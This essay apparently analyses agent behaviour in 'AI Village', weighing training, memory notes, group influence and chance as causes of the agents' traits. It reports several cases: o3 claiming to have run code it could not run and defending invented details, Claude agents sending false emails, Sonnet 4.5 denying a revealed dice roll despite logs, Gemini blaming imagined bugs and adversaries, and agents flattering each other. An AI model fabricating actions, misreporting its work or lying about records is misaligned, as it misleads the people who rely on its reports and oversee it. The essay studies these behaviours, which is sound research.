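Transluce, a research organisation that examines AI models, found behaviour closer to that seen in the Village. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), it tested an early version that had no tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway, and in one conversation it said it had used its own MacBook Pro. When testers questioned such claims, it often made up more details to defend them. Transluce also found that such false claims were more common in OpenAI's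 o-series than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

The laptop that o3 invented in Transluce's conversations is the same kind of invention as the phone, the budget and the contact list. In those conversations, o3 had no teammates and no memory of earlier sessions. With this evidence and the staff's own tests of o3 with an empty memory, we can attribute its invention of tools and actions to training with some confidence. The evidence doesn't support the same conclusion about "ops lead", because o3 had no team to lead in Transluce's conversations.

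Gemini's despair also appeared outside the Village. In the summer of 2025, people who used Gemini for programming posted transcripts in which it failed to fix a bug and then repeatedly called itself a disgrace. Logan Kilpatrick, who led product work on Gemini for developers at Google, described this as "an annoying infinite looping bug" that the company was working to fix, and joked that Gemini was not having that bad a day. *Anatomy Of Gemini's Infinite Loop Of Self-Deprecation* (bclarkcodes, 2025) discusses the failure in the context of the market pressure on AI companies that year. OpenAI was under the same pressure, so the pressure cannot explain why Gemini in particular had the problem.

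*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) measured distress-like text by giving models problems and repeatedly rejecting their answers. Gemini models and Gemma, a related family whose weights Google makes public, produced such text, and the other families tested did not. Base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as assistants, produced it at similar rates across developers. Assistant training increased the rate in Gemma but reduced it in Qwen and OLMo, two other open families. Further training on only 280 pairs of better and worse answers cut Gemma's highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%.

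That is the best evidence that training caused any of the traits seen in the Village. It supports Tekofsky's impression that Gemini 2.5's sadness was fairly stable, since more and more people were running into it. But it concerns how a model reacts to failure. The named bugs, the manifesto and the belief in an intelligent adversary are theories about why the failure happened, and people who rejected Gemma's answers to a puzzle would never have seen such a theory develop.

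Gemini's trouble with clicking also came with the model, since Binksmith and his colleagues had to give the Gemini agents extra reminders about coordinates. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore came to the Village already prone to misclicking and to despairing at failure, but on the first day it had no explanation that connected the two.

### Thirty-eight errors and one correction

Memory could explain some of the differences in how the agents described themselves. Tekofsky gives the example of an agent whose notes list 37 interface errors. The agent records its next misclick as the 38th, and a correction from staff adds only one line against all those entries.

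Suppose that each time the agent shortens its notes, every line has an even chance of surviving. After three rewrites, the correction has a one-in-eight chance of remaining. About five of the 38 errors remain on average, and the chance that all of them are gone is roughly 0.6%. Even if the agent has no preference for its own theory, it is likely to end up with a few errors and no correction.

Real agents merge lines of memory rather than dropping them at random, so 38 entries can become one sentence saying that the interface is unreliable. This is worse than random loss because the sentence leaves out details that might have led the agent to reconsider. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, in a passage that Kozobarich quotes, "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle". DeepSeek-V3.2 expected to read its own memory the next day and wrote, "I will believe it".

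The December 2025 correction doesn't fit this example, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded it prominently in its notes, as the "Great Misinterpretation", but was reporting bugs again within about ten days. The note was evidently not enough while Gemini kept misclicking and taking each misclick for a bug.

The June 2026 intervention came closer to an experiment, since Gemini's notes changed while the model stayed the same. According to AI Village, the retraction was still in the notes a week later, and Gemini had stopped fighting its adversary but still blamed bugs. Gemini's belief in an adversary therefore depended on the notes, while its misclicking and its habit of blaming the software did not, or at least not on the part that was changed. The other agents may also have contributed to the change, since they had been arguing with Gemini at the same time.

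An agent's notes can also affect how it responds to other agents. When the agents had to design a leader for themselves by fine-tuning a model, GPT-5.5 proposed an inadequate specification, and Claude Opus 4.7 immediately agreed and expanded it. Staff looked at Opus 4.7's memory and thought it had primed the agent to seek consensus and avoid distractions. Opus 4.7 may have agreed because it is generally agreeable or because it was following its own notes.

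Staff have seen the same models behave differently with and without a history. Tekofsky asked agents with empty memories to open a Twitter account. All the Claudes declined, either because they considered it unethical or because they met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors. GPT-5 kept trying. Claudes in the main Village had been tweeting for months, and Tekofsky remarked that long-running agents sometimes lack objections that fresh ones have, though she wasn't sure why. Part of the reason is that staff had set up the accounts in the main Village, so those Claudes were never asked to open one.

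She was similarly cautious about GPT-5.1, which seemed surprisingly concerned with ethics and drew up rules of its own. She said this might be a feature of the model or a persona it had developed through its memory. In July 2026 staff told GPT-5.1 to maximise ethical behaviour in the Village, and after that nobody could tell whether its concern with ethics was its own inclination or a result of the assignment.

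### The company of other agents

The agents spend far more time reading one another's messages than messages from people. Tekofsky compares this to the saying that you are the average of the five people you spend the most time with. She describes the agents cheering on each other's mistakes, and she once saw all ten stop what they were doing to tell her that her instruction was a great idea.

Kozobarich's best example is the Global Data Mosaic of 2025. Staff had given the agents a way to ask people for help with physical tasks and encouraged them to think of uses for it. The agents took five minutes to come up with a project too big to carry out. Claude Opus 4 suggested a work of art visible from a satellite, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced this to a scavenger hunt. The others then added time capsules, sensors, surveys of public infrastructure and a relay across 24 time zones, calling each addition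 "brilliant" or "exceptionally well-conceived". o3 started on a flowchart with three datasets and an analytics dashboard.

Each agent contributed in its usual way, but the result depended on the group. Nobody would have praised the dashboard if o3 had been alone, and the scavenger hunt might not have turned into anything else with only Gemini there.

Agreement can override even a record that the agents can check. During the saboteur game of March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the chat that it had rolled a one, which made it the saboteur. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed, but Sonnet denied revealing anything, even after Opus 4.6 produced timestamped logs. Some agents could not find the message, and Opus 4.5 apologised for "amplifying unverified information". On another occasion, DeepSeek-V3.2 read the irregular indentation in GPT-5's code as a string of the letters E and G, and the agents voted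 GPT-5 out although the code contained no hidden egg.

People have observed this outside the Village too. Kozobarich describes an experiment on the "Mandela effect", false memories that many people share. After group discussions in which other agents gave persuasive but false evidence, AI agents later repeated the falsehoods as memories. She also reports that agents working for the political scientist Andy Hall expanded a 200-word constitution to nearly 10,000 words and spent more time on procedure than on policy. In floomf2653's *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, an outside reader answers a draft by three Village agents with a case study of the same problem.

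Newcomers can inherit beliefs too. The second copy of Claude Opus 4.5, which arrived in January 2026, wrote in a history of the Village that staff had once denied the existence of a document and the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". The document was probably o3's Environment Matrix sheet of August 2025. If so, the copy was retelling a grievance from five months before it arrived. Kozobarich treats the document as a hallucination, but the sheet did exist, so the agents may have been right in this case.

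All of this explains why agents come to share an error, but it is much less useful for explaining why they differ. If constant conversation were the main influence on character, the agents should have grown more alike. Yet o3, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro spent the summer of 2025 in the same chat and ended it with very different habits.

The company of other agents could still create differences by giving agents roles. Once an agent has called itself head of operations, others send it their status reports, and it has more reason to think it is in charge. An agent known for bug reports hears about everyone's bugs. Gemini 2.5 Pro became the Village's authority on failure this way, and its reputation helped keep its notes full. The effect is hard to isolate because an agent usually claims a role before others treat it that way.

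Agents' responses to company also vary, both between agents and over time. During the merchandise contest, every model family helped its competitors. By 2026 some agents agreed to collaborate while others insisted on competing, and AI Village says it does not know why. Newer models may be less inclined to agree, but staff had also changed the goals, the rooms and the prompts.

### Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5

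From 26 January 2026 the Village had two agents running Claude Opus 4.5. The original used the ordinary scaffolding, and the second used a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line programming tool. AI Digest's *Opus 4.5 (Claude Code)* covers the second agent up to March. The figures below on directing and messages come from a later chart on the original agent's profile.

| | Ordinary scaffolding | Claude Code |
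|---|---|---|
| Messages per hour | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| Requests per hour, given minus received | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Largest count | 845,000 poetic fragments | more than 400,000 news stories |
| As saboteur | Lied about its dice roll | Hid a cockatrice, an egg-laying monster, and revealed it afterwards |

The agents are most clearly alike in their huge counts. In a contest to publish breaking news, the Claude Code copy wrote a script to collect notices from the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Within days, its total grew from 2,700 stories to over 400,000, including everything from 2012. The original later announced its fragments by the thousand, and AI Digest concludes that the original turns any goal into something countable.

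Both also had a habit of reporting that nothing was happening. The original repeatedly announced in its first week that it was waiting. During the park clean-up campaign, the Claude Code copy posted that the number of comments on a sign-up page was "steady at 20", six minutes after its previous update.

This is some evidence for training, but the copies could read each other's messages, and the original seems to have started its largest counts after the other copy's success with the Federal Register. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 also reached huge totals, which suggests a Claude habit, but so did Gemini 3.1 Pro, with thousands of scripted arithmetic games. Any capable agent may do this when given a script and a number to increase.

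The original made more requests than it received, while the Claude Code copy received more than it made. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 are nearly as far apart on the same chart. So how much an agent directs others is not a fixed property of its model, whatever o3's record shows about o3. The two copies probably differed because of their tools. Agents that got stuck in GitHub's web pages asked the Claude Code copy to merge their work because it could do so with a typed command.

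Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its profile of the Claude Code copy that the command line produced "systematically different behavior patterns", above all automation in large batches. But the original agent automated just as heavily in the ordinary scaffolding, which undermines this explanation.

Staff compared only the copies' competence, so it remains unknown whether two Opus 4.5s would exaggerate equally in emails to strangers.

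### Successors that lost a habit

Gemini 3.1 Pro joined in March 2026. AI Digest's profile of it mentions no adversary, and it took responsibility for mistakes that Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have blamed on the system. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had the extra instructions about clicking, which should have reduced the number of failures to explain, by June, when it was writing its manifesto. The difference between them must therefore lie in the model, the older agent's notes or the work each was doing. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much of its work through scripts, where a misclick is impossible.

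The newer agent kept Gemini 2.5 Pro's vocabulary. In one morning it wrote a 239-chapter thesis about hardware called the "Architecture of Friction", a title close to the "Atlas of Friction" in Gemini 2.5 Pro's old notes. Its memory from November 2026 records 63 followers as a success "held against structural decay" and refers to suspended "GUI evasion protocols". Not every Gemini in the Village develops a sense of persecution, but the grand style looks like a trait of the Gemini family. The agent could also have picked up the phrases from Gemini 2.5 Pro's messages, which it had been reading for months.

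Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol lost more than o3. o3 constantly gave other agents tasks and announced results it had not checked. Sol asked for something only once, and it checked results that nobody had announced. According to AI Digest, Sol audited its bets after election night and found 20 losing ones, worth 186 mana, that the prediction market had not reported to it. Sol also found that at least 13 of the 38 "CORRECT" verdicts in Kimi K3's forecasting work predated the claims they were supposed to judge. When Sol wrongly corrected another agent about the origin of a phrase, it withdrew the correction on its own page.

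Sol kept o3's fondness for records. It spent weeks polishing a trading procedure, much as o3 and GPT-5 had spent weeks on spreadsheets. This fondness is the best candidate for an OpenAI trait that lasted from 2025 to 2026.

Training is the obvious explanation for Sol's accuracy, because Sol already had better habits when its memory was empty. It is a poorer explanation for why Sol made only one request. Sol's goal was to run its own prediction-market account, so it had no reason to organise anybody. o3 spent most of its time on team goals, which someone had to coordinate. If o3 had been given Sol's assignment, it might have given few orders, but it would probably still have invented some trades.

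### One copy of each model

In August 2026 staff were running one copy each of 27 different models. When two agents behave differently, the cause may be the model, the notes, the assignment, the room or chance. Comparing more agents does not separate these causes, because each new agent also has its own history.

Chance affects an agent more than a person, because the agent rereads its first interpretation in every later prompt. Tekofsky calls this a butterfly effect. The false claims about Heifer began when one Claude slightly misread a polite email. If it had read the email correctly, the Claudes might have a much better record for October 2025, even with the same training and memory system. Their invented figures for the puzzle game in November suggest that they would have made false claims eventually, but the size of the gap between them and Gemini depended partly on luck.

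Having several Claude agents doesn't make up for the missing repetitions. Four Claudes wrote false emails about Heifer, but they had all read the same message from Sonnet 4.5, so treating them as four independent cases would overstate the evidence against the Claude family. For unusual individuals, there is no repetition at all. Staff report that Claude Opus 5 is rare among the agents in preferring goals where others can catch it cheating. The Village has only one Opus 5, so staff can't tell whether that describes the model or only this copy.

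Staff already start side Villages for small tests, so they could run several copies of each model from empty memories, in rooms isolated from one another. They could also swap memories between models. If a Claude started reporting an adversary after receiving Gemini 2.5 Pro's memory from June 2026, and a fresh Gemini 2.5 Pro did not, the memory would be responsible. Kozobarich and Horwitz tried a much less formal test when they showed their article to a Gemini model outside the Village. It raised the question of whether it would also become a "Bug Czar" there and answered, "Given the right context... probably."
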